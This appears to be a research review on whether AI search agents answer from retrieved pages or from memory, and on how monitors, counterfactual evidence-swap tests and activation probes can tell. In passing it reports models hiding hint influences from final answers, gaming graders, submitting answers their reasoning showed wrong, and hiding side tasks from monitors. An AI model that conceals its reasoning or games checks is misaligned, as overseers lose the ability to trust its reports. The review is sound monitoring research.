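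Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of responses flagged it. The psychology documents misled the models most often, and the models flagged them least often. GPT-5.4 flagged conflicts far more often than the other four models.

The models differed in where they flagged the conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro mentioned it substantially more often in their reasoning than in the justification they wrote for the user, so a user who saw only the answer would have missed many of these warnings. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged it far more often in its justifications than in its reasoning. A monitoring program that read only the reasoning would have missed most of what Claude disclosed.

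In every model, responses that flagged the conflict were much more likely to keep the memorised answer. The most common failure was what Luo and colleagues call silent adoption, in which the model follows the false document without mentioning any conflict. Gemini and Qwen were the most prone to flagged adoption, in which the model points out the conflict but follows the document anyway, so a flag doesn't prove that the model answered from memory.

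The absence of a flag is even less informative. Suppose one in ten of an agent's answers involves a conflict, and the agent flags a third of those and never raises a false alarm. Seeing no flag then lowers the probability of a conflict only from 10% to about 7%.

The second part of the study used more realistic requests. One document concerned an 18-year-old with a stab wound to the chest and signs of blood collecting around the heart. The correct next step is to drain the sac around the heart, but the document recommended draining the chest cavity. The researchers presented this false advice as a LinkedIn post, a short encyclopaedic article with references, or a formal medical paper. The user wanted help either expanding personal study notes (low stakes) or updating an emergency department's treatment protocol (high stakes).

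Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes requests more often than the other models. GPT-5.4 usually did the work but corrected the false claim more often than any other model. Only these two complied less when the stakes were high. Overall, the stakes made little difference to how often models flagged a conflict. The more formal the document was, the less likely the models were to make clear which claims came from it and which came from their own knowledge.

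Plausibility had a much larger effect. The five models rated each document from impossible to already true, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about 25% of the most plausible ones. Users most need help with plausible errors, because they are least likely to catch those themselves.

The study has several limits as evidence about search agents. The user supplied the document, so the models didn't search or compare sources, and each conversation had a single turn. The models had no system prompt, and one that told them to report conflicts might have made them do so considerably more often. The models themselves, not experts, rated plausibility. They occasionally flagged conflicts even when given true documents, though much less often, so some flags may have been responses to other errors in the generated text.

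The decorative-trace argument would still hold even if an agent disclosed every conflict between the page and its memory, because there is nothing to disclose when the two agree. The results do show that a monitor can't assume there was no conflict just because the trace contains no warning.

### Reasoning text and the final answer

Young studied a similar gap between reasoning and answers in a task without search or documents. Twelve open-weight reasoning models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, each with a misleading hint. The hint might be a professor's opinion, an earlier answer, or a claim that someone had obtained the answer key without permission. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong option that the hint pointed to. Young then searched the reasoning and the answer separately for keywords related to the hint.

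| Where the keywords appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

In 55.4% of all hint-following cases, the reasoning contained hint-related words but the answer didn't. Among the cases where the reasoning contained such words, the answer lacked them 63% of the time. Answers very rarely mentioned a hint that the reasoning had left out.

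The reasoning-only share was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. On a question about attitudes to media censorship, the hint claimed unauthorised access to the answer key. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B discussed the hint in its reasoning but answered only "B". DeepSeek-R1 also answered "B" but told the user that its choice came from the hint about the answer key.

Much of the gap arises because the models with the largest gaps mostly answered with just a letter, which leaves out all of the reasoning. Some omissions do look deliberate, though. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B wrote in its reasoning, "I will not explicitly state 'D is false' in the final reasoning". In another, DeepSeek-R1's answer gave a medical explanation that had appeared nowhere in its reasoning, which pointed to a different option. A reader would have taken this explanation for the model's actual reason.

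The method probably overstates the gap somewhat. The keywords included ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can turn up by chance in thousands of words of reasoning but not in a one-letter answer. Young also counted every case where a model chose the hinted wrong option, even though some models would have chosen it without the hint. About 6.5% of cases ran into a length limit, which may have cut off some answers, though Young estimates this added at most about three percentage points.

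The main finding that applies to search agents is that a final answer can omit an influence that is plain in the reasoning. The percentages don't apply, because a model can easily mention a hint in its prompt, whereas a memorised fact has no visible source. In 11.8% of cases, neither the reasoning nor the final answer contained the keywords, which suggests that reading both isn't always enough, although some of these models may have mentioned the hint in other words.

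Luo and colleagues' result for Claude Sonnet 5 is also a reason not to assume that reasoning always contains more than the answer. Young tested no closed models, and most of the answers with the largest omissions were very short, whereas Luo and colleagues required a written justification. Either difference could explain why Young found almost no disclosures that appeared only in the answer, while Luo and colleagues found many from Claude.

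### Faithful reasoning and successful monitoring

A monitor could be useful even if the reasoning it reads omits some causes of the answer, and complete reasoning would not guarantee that the monitor works. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three properties. Reasoning is visible if an observer can read it, and faithful if it reflects the internal computation that produced the answer. A behaviour is monitorable if a given monitor can detect it in new cases more accurately than a simple baseline, such as always guessing the most common label.

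In their first experiment, models looked for security flaws in computer code, and a jury of three OpenAI models graded each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. It graded one model's analyses correctly 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have achieved by labelling every analysis "correct". Across three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one incorrect analysis, the model claimed that a program would overflow its memory because two of its steps measured a piece of text differently. The steps in fact stopped at the same point, but all three jurors accepted the explanation.

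Li and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that the reasoning reflected the model's internal computation. When they altered the internal activity associated with identifying a flaw, the verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 cases for random alterations, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The jury's failure doesn't necessarily mean that the reasoning was unfaithful, because two people who graded the same material agreed with each other moderately well, and far better than the jury agreed with either.

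In the second experiment, a model answered factual questions after reading a hint that an expert endorsed a wrong option. A GPT-5.4 monitor correctly identified whether the hint had changed the answer in all 22 selected cases. A rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success did not show whether the reasoning was useful. About 73% of the traces mentioned the expert, but seven attempts to locate the hint's effect inside the model failed, so it remains unknown whether those mentions described how the hint affected the answers.

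A monitor for search agents can therefore be excellent at one task and have no evidence about another. It might identify without error whether an agent opened a page that supports its answer, but that would not establish that the page determined the answer. An agent could also describe its use of a legal document honestly while the monitor failed to notice that the agent had misread it.

Li and colleagues propose that developers list every link that a claim about oversight requires and mark each one as supported, unsupported or assumed. Under that standard, a developer with an accurate page-checking program could claim that the pages support the agent's answers, but the claim that the agent got its answers from those pages would remain conditional until someone tested that link.

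They also distinguish raw reasoning from the summaries that some providers release instead. A summary may leave out hesitation and self-correction, or make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. If a monitor receives only a summary, the absence of an early guess or a doubt about a page is even weaker evidence, because the summary may have omitted what the model wrote.

### Measurements in system cards

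Developers publish some of their own tests in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, reports a 0% rate of bad behaviour in an evaluation of misreporting flawed results. No earlier Anthropic model had achieved this. In a separate test of coding sessions, the model reported dishonestly on its own work about a fifth as often as Claude Mythos Preview and about a seventeenth as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

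These results are encouraging, but they don't measure how often agents ignore search evidence. An agent can report every flaw it finds in its results and still answer a familiar question from memory. To detect this, a test would have to change or remove the evidence and check whether the answer changed.

The same card describes the faithfulness of the model's reasoning as very high. Anthropic defines faithfulness as how accurately the reasoning reflects the model's subsequent behaviour. An agent is faithful by that definition if it writes down a guess, says it will look for confirmation, and then gives the guess as its answer. The measure helps predict what an agent will do next, but it doesn't show whether the retrieved pages could have changed the answer.

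The card also reports that in roughly 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 speculated in its written reasoning about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. In some of these cases, it submitted an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that in a small but not negligible fraction of episodes, similar reasoning occurred without appearing in the text.

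More recent cards are less reassuring about monitoring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports that the model was less likely than earlier ones to invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. But it was also among the most capable models the company had tested at controlling the content of its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor". On factual questions without search, the model declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones. An agent that declines less often might also be more likely to answer from memory after a failed search, although the test doesn't establish this.

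OpenAI similarly reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The company now runs a system that looks for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users' requests involve tools.

If newer models can control their reasoning text more closely, a monitor should give less weight to what that text omits. As long as separate software writes the tool log and the agent can't alter it, a monitor can still use the log to establish which pages the agent received and whether they support its answer.

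## Which outside tests show whether the evidence changed the answer?

A log can show that an agent opened a page naming A as chief executive and then answered A. To find out whether the page affected the answer, a tester must run the agent again with different evidence. The tester needs to control what the search tool returns, but doesn't need access to the model's weights or internal activity.

The basic measure is a difference between two probabilities:

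evidence effect = P(answer | evidence) − P(answer | evidence removed or altered)

"Answer" here means the answer from the original run. If that answer was A, and the agent answers A in 90% of runs with the page and 20% without it, the effect is 0.7. An effect of zero means the page made no difference to how often the agent answered A, and a negative effect means the page made A less likely.

Both probabilities should come from the same questions, because questions differ greatly in difficulty. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) compared 1,200 questions about Wikipedia texts with versions that replaced the names and numbers with invented ones. They made ten such versions of each question and calculated the difference question by question. To estimate the uncertainty, they resampled whole documents, since the twelve questions about each document aren't independent.

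### Four ways to change the evidence

The simplest test is to turn off the tools and ask the question again. A correct answer shows that memory or a good guess is enough to answer the question, but not that the agent relied on memory when it had the page. A wrong answer doesn't fully rule out memory either, because a passage on the topic may help a model recall something that the question alone does not. Abbas and colleagues identified 205 claims for which Qwen2.5-7B did not give the original value without passages. When they altered that value in the passages, the model gave the original value for six of those claims.

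Turning off the tools also removes the whole search and usually changes the instructions. A more limited test deletes only the retrieved evidence from the context. If the answer changes, the agent probably needed the deleted text. If it doesn't, the agent may have used memory, another copy of the fact, or something it had already written in its reasoning.

A third test replaces A with B on the page. If the agent then answers B, it almost certainly took B from the page. If it still answers A, it has ignored or rejected the page, provided that no copy of A remains in its context. In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) build a training set of 99,094 such swaps because they hold that only a contradiction can show whether an answer follows the text or happens to agree with it. Abbas and colleagues discarded 19–24% of their records because the answer contained neither the original value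 nor the false one, and those cases may differ from the rest.

The fourth test replaces the original page with an irrelevant one of about the same length. If the agent no longer answers A, either it needed the original page or the new one misled it. If it still answers A, memory or another copy was probably enough.

*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), which studies a way of loading documents into a model's weights, uses random passages from other questions as a control. It also makes two copies of a passage that differ only in the invented value each gives for one fact. If the system's answer matches whichever copy it received, the answer must have come from that copy. Both copies are equally artificial, so the oddness of the edit can't explain why the answers differ.

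### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, an agent answers 160 questions correctly with evidence. A tester deletes the evidence and asks again, and 80 of the answers stay correct. For those 80 questions, the tester then supplies a page altered to give a different answer. The agent follows the page on 50 and keeps its original answer on 30.

| After deletion | After the swap | Answers | Interpretation |
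|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Not run | 80 | The agent needed the evidence |
| Stayed correct | Followed the page | 50 | Memory was enough, but the page could change the answer |
| Stayed correct | Kept the original | 30 | The agent ignored or rejected the page |

Judging by deletion alone, 50% of the answers seem to come from memory. The swap puts the share that ignores the evidence at 30/160, or about 19%. The 95% margin of error is

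1.96 × √(0.1875 × 0.8125 / 160) ≈ 0.06

or about 6 percentage points either way.

The gap between 50% and 19% comes from the 50 overdetermined answers in the middle row. Memory and the page both supported these answers, so the agent could still answer correctly without the page. Deleting the page measures how often memory was sufficient, while swapping in a contradicting page measures how often the answer stayed the same despite the contradiction.

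An agent may treat a page that contradicts its memory differently from one that agrees with it, so neither figure measures the share of the original answers that came from memory.

The calculation also assumes that the 80 answers that changed after deletion would also have changed after a swap. In the data from Abbas and colleagues, about 3% of comparable claims survived the swap. At that rate, two more answers in the example would count as ignoring the page, bringing the total to 20%. Running the swap on all 160 questions would be safer.

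The same gap appears in real results. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 52% of the claims without passages, but it kept the original value after a swap for only 8%. Abbas and colleagues also tested whether deletion could identify the claims they had attributed to memory based on the swap. They removed one passage at a time and measured how much less likely the claim became. Across six models, this method scored between 0.54 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

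### Other copies of the answer

A test that deletes or swaps evidence fails if the agent can still read the original answer elsewhere. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *One Fact, Many Places*, using long documents with charts and tables. One report includes the finding that 92% of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The figure appears in a chart and a sentence on page 7 and in another chart and sentence on page 34, so covering the first chart leaves three copies.

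In one test, four models received sets of six pages that always included a second copy of the fact. Depending on the model, 41–56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the location marked as the source was covered, but became wrong when every copy that had been found was covered. Someone who covered only the marked location would have wrongly concluded that these answers didn't depend on the document. Covering random lines of the same total area changed only 4–10% of answers, so the damage to the page doesn't explain the result.

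Covering a fact in one location tests whether the model's answer depended on that location, and covering every copy tests whether it depended on the fact at all. Yuan and colleagues point out that neither test can identify which copy the model used.

To control for copies, a tester has to check everything in the agent's context, including page titles, search extracts, the question and the agent's own earlier reasoning. Abbas and colleagues at first left passage titles unedited. Correcting for values still visible in titles and questions lowered the measured rate on one question set from 16.2% to 2.4%.

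Automatic replacement can also miss copies of the original name. Ju and colleagues found the name gone from all 200 altered passages they checked, but all 200 came from one of their two source collections. In an example they print from the other collection, the expected answer is "Sri Lanka", but the altered passage still states that the rufiyaa is the currency of the Maldives. This may be a mistake in the printed table, but if the passage really reads that way, a model that answers "Maldives" has read it correctly.

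Removing every matching word or number removes too much, because a figure such as 41% can appear in unrelated places. When Yuan and colleagues covered every block of text containing a matching phrase or number, they covered three times as much of the page as when a model first checked whether each block stated the same fact. Covering every match also changed whether the answer was correct for 9.5% of control questions, compared with 3.3% when a model checked the blocks first.

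### Implausible swaps

An agent can reject a page without remembering the right answer if the page's claim is absurd, as some of the swaps in the PopQA study are. One swap by Ju and colleagues gives the actor David Soul's birthplace as "Amritsar, Illinois".

Models resisted distant false dates more often than close ones, so Abbas and colleagues describe their measure as resistance to contradicting evidence. They think the smallest change comes closest to testing where the answer came from.

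Making a whole document plausible takes more care than changing one name. Tighidet and colleagues wrote rules for each of their 100 documents to keep events in order, make parts add up to totals and keep numbers within believable ranges. The names of a country and its people, for example, have to change together. This took about two hours per document, even with a language model writing the first drafts.

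Partial edits can lower accuracy more than complete ones. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced a growing share of the names and numbers with invented ones, accuracy fell until about half had been replaced, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. A half-edited page combines facts the model learned in training with claims that contradict them. A tester who wants to change one fact should also change whatever follows from it.

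When a test replaces a document's names and numbers with invented ones, a wrong answer is poor evidence that the model answered from memory unless it matches the original answer. The invented material can itself make the question harder. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, all nine models in the study were 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points less accurate on the invented versions, but only 1.0–3.2% of their wrong answers matched the answer from the real document.

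Testers can compare edits that change a fact with edits that only reword the text. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, the agent responded correctly to about 69% of the edits that should have made it change or withdraw its answer, and it kept its answer after 92% of paraphrases. Since rewording alone can change some answers, a tester who swaps a fact shouldn't assume that the new fact caused every change in the answer.

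Choosing the passage before editing it also helps, because differences in retrieval then don't affect the comparison. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this in *FIDES*, which tests a method for making models follow documents. GPT-4 rewrote only the words that contained the answer, and people checked that the result was plausible. The researchers also tested the method on unedited passages to see how it behaved when the evidence and the model's memory agreed.

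### Distracting replacement pages

Replacing a retrieved page with an irrelevant one removes the evidence, but it may also introduce a wrong answer. In *LiveBrowseComp*, agents that could retrieve only unhelpful pages scored far below the same models without tools. A drop in accuracy after the replacement can therefore overstate how much the agent needed the original page.

An empty context avoids the distraction but changes the length and layout of the input. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, faced this choice when they designed a reward for useful searches. Their measure uses the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer:

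gain = log P(correct answer | retrieved documents) − average log P(correct answer | random documents)

The random documents come from searches for other questions, so they resemble real results in length and structure. An empty context gave the worst training results of the alternatives tested. The gain was close to zero, and sometimes slightly negative, when the model already knew the answer. As with deletion, a small effect doesn't show that the documents were irrelevant or that the model ignored them. The measure also requires the model's word probabilities, which the developers of many commercial models don't provide.

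A tester can use several replacements to tell whether the answer changed because the evidence was missing or because the replacement distracted the agent. These could include a notice that the search found nothing, a random page, and a page on the same topic without the answer. If the agent still answers A after the notice but answers C after a page about C, the page probably misled it. If it stops answering A with all three replacements, that is a much stronger sign that it needed the original evidence. The tester should keep the notice's wording the same throughout, because the tool-refusal experiments showed that some models decline to answer when given such a notice.

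### Variation between identical runs

Agents often give different answers even when nothing has changed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six coding-agent configurations ten times each on the same tasks. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Some variation remained even when the model always chose its most likely next word. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) ran a GPT-4o search agent 64 times on each question and found substantial inconsistency on individual questions.

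This variation biases any test that starts from correct answers. Some of the 160 answers in the worked example may have been right by luck and would have changed in a second run with the same evidence. If an unchanged rerun gives 152 correct answers, the effect of deletion is 152/160 − 80/160 = 0.45, whereas comparing with the original run would give 0.50.

The tester should therefore rerun the unaltered version as many times as the altered one and compare the rates for each question. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, also recommends calculating in advance how many runs are needed to detect an effect of a given size. Rerunning a question reduces the noise in its results, but a tester still needs many questions to estimate how the agent behaves in general.

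### Agents that change their search path

If a tester edits a page early in a run, the agent may write a different next query and never see the pages it found in the original run. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) describes an agent asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. One passage named Linda Lingle as the governor but didn't give her party. The agent searched for her name and found the party in another passage.

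Deleting the first passage just before the final answer would probably change nothing, because the agent already has the passage that gives the party. Deleting the first passage before the second search could stop the agent from finding the party. Both are valid tests, but the late deletion tests whether the final answer depends on the first passage, while the early deletion tests that passage's effect on the whole run.

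Mukhopadhyay and colleagues measured how a document affects an agent's whole run by deleting one document at a time, keeping everything the agent had done before that point, and letting it continue. From 23,322 deletions, they calculated a score combining changes in the answer, the quality of the next search and the number of rounds. The score barely correlated with how much the document helped a model that read it on its own. By this score, about 37% of the documents helped the agent.

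That percentage is hard to interpret without a replay in which nothing was deleted. The typical deletion changed nothing, and on average the answers were slightly better after a deletion. Some of the apparent benefits may be ordinary variation between runs, which the researchers reduced but acknowledge they could not eliminate.

A tester can isolate the text's effect on the final answer by freezing the run. Selvam and Ghosh turned off live search, rebuilt each saved conversation and changed a single feature of it. Before the model wrote a new answer, a program compared digital fingerprints of the rest of the conversation and stopped the trial if any differed. Freezing the run keeps the search path from changing, but the agent's saved reasoning may still contain the original answer, which the tester has to remove or take into account.

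*A Control Architecture for Training-Free Memory Use* (2026) shows why a test should keep the retrieved notes fixed. The paper tests the effect of editing notes that a model could look up while solving arithmetic problems. When the model could retrieve different notes on each rerun, the effect of an edit was mixed with the effect of those changes in retrieval. When the retrieved notes were fixed, helpful and harmful edits gave different results only on problems where the model could see an edited note. The identical results on the other problems are a good check that nothing else had changed.

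A tester can also separate finding evidence from reading it by supplying the text directly. Pagadala and colleagues did this in one of their experiments, and kept the passages in the same order when they varied the wording of the earlier answer. If an agent answers B when it receives the swapped page directly but A when it has to search for it, the problem is probably in the search. Running both versions repeatedly would show whether the difference is reliable.

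### Testing a single answer during use

An average can be reliable even when the individual results behind it are unreliable. When Selvam and Ghosh repeated part of their study on identical saved sessions, some individual citation decisions changed, but the average effect only went from 0.54 extra citations to 0.55. Someone monitoring a live agent has to judge individual answers, usually without knowing which ones are correct.

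One proposal is to cover the evidence an agent cites and withhold its answer if the answer stays the same. Yuan and colleagues calculated what this rule would do if the model always cited the right location. For one model, it would withhold 86% of the correct answers whose supporting fact also appeared elsewhere in the input, and 16% of those without another copy. Only 18% of the locations this model actually cited overlapped with the evidence at all, so the rule could also fail by covering the wrong text.

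Abbas and colleagues tried flagging answers that probably came from memory, using the change in the model's word probabilities when the passages were removed. Let c be the cost of missing such an answer, measured against the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is worthwhile only if the share of flags that are correct exceeds

1 / (1 + c)

If a missed case is as bad as a false alarm, flagging helps only when more than half the flags are correct. The best result on any of the six models was 45%. If a missed case is five times as bad, the threshold falls to 17%, and flagging can help. The largest reduction in total harm from the two errors was 46%, but it required flagging 35% of one model's answers.

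A monitor can still use average results to decide which answers to check. Abbas and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B resisted the altered passage for 13% of the values it could produce without passages and 3% of those it could not. Running the question without tools would therefore help identify the riskier answers, which are the ones the agent can also give from memory, although most of these would still follow a changed page. These rates vary widely between models and tests, so the monitor should use rates measured on the same agent and type of question.

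An operator can also run swap tests on a random sample of completed sessions. With 160 answers and a rate near 19%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 650 answers. The operator should run these tests on saved copies, with email, purchases and other external actions disabled, so that the false evidence can't affect anything outside the test.

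To check a single important answer, the operator can rerun the final step several times with the original page, which supports answer A, and several times with a copy edited to support a plausible alternative, B. If the agent nearly always answers A with the first and B with the second, it would probably have noticed a change on that page, such as a new chief executive. The original A may still have come from memory. If the agent keeps answering A with the edited page, the operator should check whether A still appears elsewhere in the material the agent was given, and whether the agent had a good reason to distrust the edited page, before concluding that it ignored the evidence.

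## Can signals inside the model show which source it used?

Researchers have looked for signs of an answer's source in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text and produces the answer. Anyone who has the model's weights can record them. Researchers turned to activations because rerunning an agent with an edited page can't show where its original answer came from if the original page and the model's memory agreed.

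### Two routes to a fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). Each layer adds to the numbers in the list, and after the last layer the model converts the result into a score for every possible next token.

A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. It consists of many separate units called heads. The keys and values that a model stores for each token belong to these heads: a key works like a label, and a value holds content. At the position where the model is writing, each head also computes a query. It compares the query with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the matches into weights w that sum to 1, and adds up the values v:

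head output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The second part, the feed-forward layer, processes each token separately, so it can only combine the information that has already reached that token's position with what the model learned in training.

Suppose a model learned that A runs a company, and a retrieved page names B. The page's route to the answer works roughly like this:

1. The model reads the page and stores a key and a value for each token, including the name B.
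2. When the model is about to write the chief executive's name, the query of some attention head matches the key stored at B.
3. The head copies information about B to the current position, which raises B's score.

The route from memory starts at the company's own name:

1. As the model processes the company's name, feed-forward layers in the middle of the stack add facts that it learned about the company, including A.
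2. Attention heads in later layers carry this information to the position where the model is writing.
3. A's score rises.

The description of the second route comes from a 2022 study by Meng and colleagues, which Fouilhé and colleagues use to interpret their own results. Both routes use attention, so activity in an attention head doesn't by itself show that the model is copying from a page. Both routes can also run at once, and the model then writes the name with the higher score.

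Fouilhé and colleagues examined where in a model the scores for the document's answer and the memorised answer begin to differ. They used the logit lens, which converts the running total after each layer into word scores, as if that layer were the last. In all the model families they tested, one answer scored clearly higher than the other only in the second half of the layers.

### Context heads and memory heads

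If some attention heads always copied from the document and others always retrieved memories, a monitor could check which were active. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) reported heads of both types. It replaced one head's output at a time with that head's output from another run and measured the effect on each competing answer. It called the heads that supported the document's answer "context heads" and those that supported the memorised answer "memory heads". Disabling memory heads made models follow the document more, and disabling context heads made them follow it less.

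Those experiments used conflicts in a single sentence, such as a false statement about a country's capital. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, also tried coherent passages that argued for the false answer. They first picked the four heads in the Gemma-2b model whose removal most favoured the document's answer in single-sentence conflicts. Removing any one of them raised that answer's probability by 0.11 to 0.18. With coherent passages, removing two of the same four heads lowered it, by 0.17 and 0.13. (The paper calls all four "context heads", although heads whose removal helps the document would normally count as memory heads.)

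The same pattern appeared when Li and colleagues disabled whole attention and feed-forward layers. Only one of Gemma's 26 feed-forward layers and six of its attention layers had a consistent effect across three conditions: no conflict, a single-sentence conflict and a coherent false passage. A component's effect seems to depend on what earlier layers pass to it.

Useful edits can also partly cancel each other out. When given a coherent false passage, Gemma assigned the memorised answer a probability of 0.03. Disabling the most helpful head raised this to 0.12, and disabling the best three raised it to 0.24, but disabling the best ten raised it only to 0.14.

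Control is still possible. Li and colleagues selected heads that helped in every type of conflict, saved their outputs from a first run and added scaled copies in a second. This usually made a model return to its memorised answer, even when a coherent passage contradicted it. But they had to test each head in several kinds of conflict first. If a monitor relies on "context heads" identified from simple capital-city prompts, those labels may not hold when an agent reads a real article.

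Two other studies suggest that a model's use of memory is harder to control than its use of the context. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) added steering vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers, to the activations of three models. They could easily make the models copy from the context by adding the vectors at various places in the input. Getting a model to recall its own answer was more fragile and depended on adding them at the tokens of the answer in the context.

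Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied conflicts between two facts both stored in a model's memory. They trained four models on contradictory facts, some about invented people and others drawn from real disputes and changes. They then replaced the output of one attention layer with that of a twin model that had not seen the contradiction. At the most effective layer, this changed the answer in 21–67% of cases for the invented people but only 14–43% for the real facts. Attention heads devoted to one of the competing facts were also much rarer in the real cases. Tests with invented conflicts may therefore make the processing inside the model look more localized than it is.

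### How to build a source probe

A probe is a small classifier that learns from examples which activation patterns go with which source, so no one has to decide what each head does. The main difficulty is finding examples with a known source.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, made examples in which only one source could supply the answer. They worked with Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B and followed the same steps for each:

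1. Take passages from Wikipedia and select up to three names in each, such as people or places.
2. Ask the model for each name in three different ways without showing it the passage. If any attempt succeeds, label the name "known", and otherwise "unknown".
3. For a known name, delete every mention of it from the passage, so that the model has to recall it. For an unknown name, leave it in the passage and delete a different name, so that the probe can't succeed just by noticing a deletion.
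4. Add an unfinished sentence that asks for the name, let the model complete it, and record the activations.
5. Train the probe to tell recalled names from copied ones.

This produced 24,000 to 27,000 examples per model. The simplest probe is a logistic regression:

P(memory) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers the probe learns, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The main version used a weighted average of the activations from all layers, which worked considerably better than using the final layer alone.

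Brink and colleagues scored most of their tests with F1, which combines the share of the probe's labels for a source that were right with the share of that source's true cases that it found. They averaged the F1 scores for the two sources, so a perfect probe would score 1. The table gives results for the main probe, which used the activations at the first token of the answer, and for the better of two classifiers given only the passage's text.

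| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia passages (F1) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Same passages, text-only classifier (F1) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Questions with a passage, answer not known (accuracy) | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| Questions with no passage (accuracy) | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| Passage contradicts memory (F1) | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Probing the activations at the last token of the name raised F1 on the Wikipedia passages to 0.94–0.96. The text-only classifiers beat chance because known and unknown names tend to appear in different kinds of passages, but the probe clearly detected much more than that difference.

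A probe that only detected whether a passage was present could also have produced the near-perfect results on outside questions, because every answer in one set came from a passage and no question in the other set had one. Brink and colleagues tested for this by pairing questions the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages. The probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory, so it was detecting more than the presence of a passage.

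A harder test used irrelevant passages that contained the answer's exact words. The main probe's score fell to 0.72, and a more complex probe's fell to 0.54, close to chance. Both had partly learned to detect whether the answer appeared in the context rather than whether the model took it from there.

This weakness matters most when the page and the model's memory agree. Brink and colleagues tried the probe on questions that the model could answer from either memory or the passage, and it attributed 87.1% of the answers to the passage. They take this as evidence that models prefer the passage when both sources would do. They may be right, but the figure doesn't measure the probe's accuracy because, as with models' own reports of their sources, nobody knows where those answers came from. Every training example had only one source, so the probe had never trained on such a case, and it may partly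 have been responding to the answer's words in the passage.

The probe in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) detects whether a statement contradicts the model's memory, not which source the model used. Contradictory and compatible statements formed separate clusters in the models' activations, but irrelevant text blurred the difference, which could be a problem for agents that read many useless pages. Such a probe could flag a possible override, but it wouldn't show whether one had happened, and it couldn't help identify the source when the page and memory agree.

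### A readable signal may not affect the answer

Even an accurate probe shows only that information about the source is present in the activations. The model may not use that information when it answers.

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, gave models false claims worded as either authoritative or doubtful. For example, one prompt stated that grass is "definitely purple" and another called this an unverified rumour. Qwen2.5-7B followed the claim much more often when it sounded authoritative. To find a direction for authority in the activations, the researchers calculated the average difference between the two wordings in prompts where the claim was true. They then swapped the activations along this direction between authoritative and doubtful false prompts, leaving the rest of the activations unchanged. Swapping across eight layers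 reproduced 68% of the wording's effect in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, which shows that the models used this signal in these prompts.

The results were different for facts about countries and American states. A direction learned from one set of facts identified the wording in the other almost perfectly, but changing the activations along it in any single layer altered the share of answers that followed the claim by at most 4 percentage points, compared with 45 to 49 points for changing the wording itself. How well the direction identified the wording was therefore a poor guide to how much it affected the answers, although changing several layers at once might have had more effect, as it did in the grass example.

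Directions also transferred badly between tasks. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from the same kind of question reproduced 57% of the wording's effect, while one learned from colour questions reproduced 9%. Shih and colleagues studied how models respond to the authority of a claim, not where an agreed answer came from, but a source detector could also transfer badly when an agent moves to a new kind of question.

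### Comparing runs with and without the document

Yu and colleagues' work on the "attribution blind spot" concerns answers that both the model's memory and the retrieved page support. They ran a model with and without a document in its context and compared the activations. They reasoned that adding a document the model had seen in training might change the computation differently than adding an unfamiliar one.

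For each layer, they subtracted the activations without the document from those with it, and then reduced the difference to a single number:

shift = (activations with document − activations without) · v

These differences vary most along the direction v. This gave 10 to 23 numbers per model, and a logistic regression used them to predict whether the document had been in the training data.

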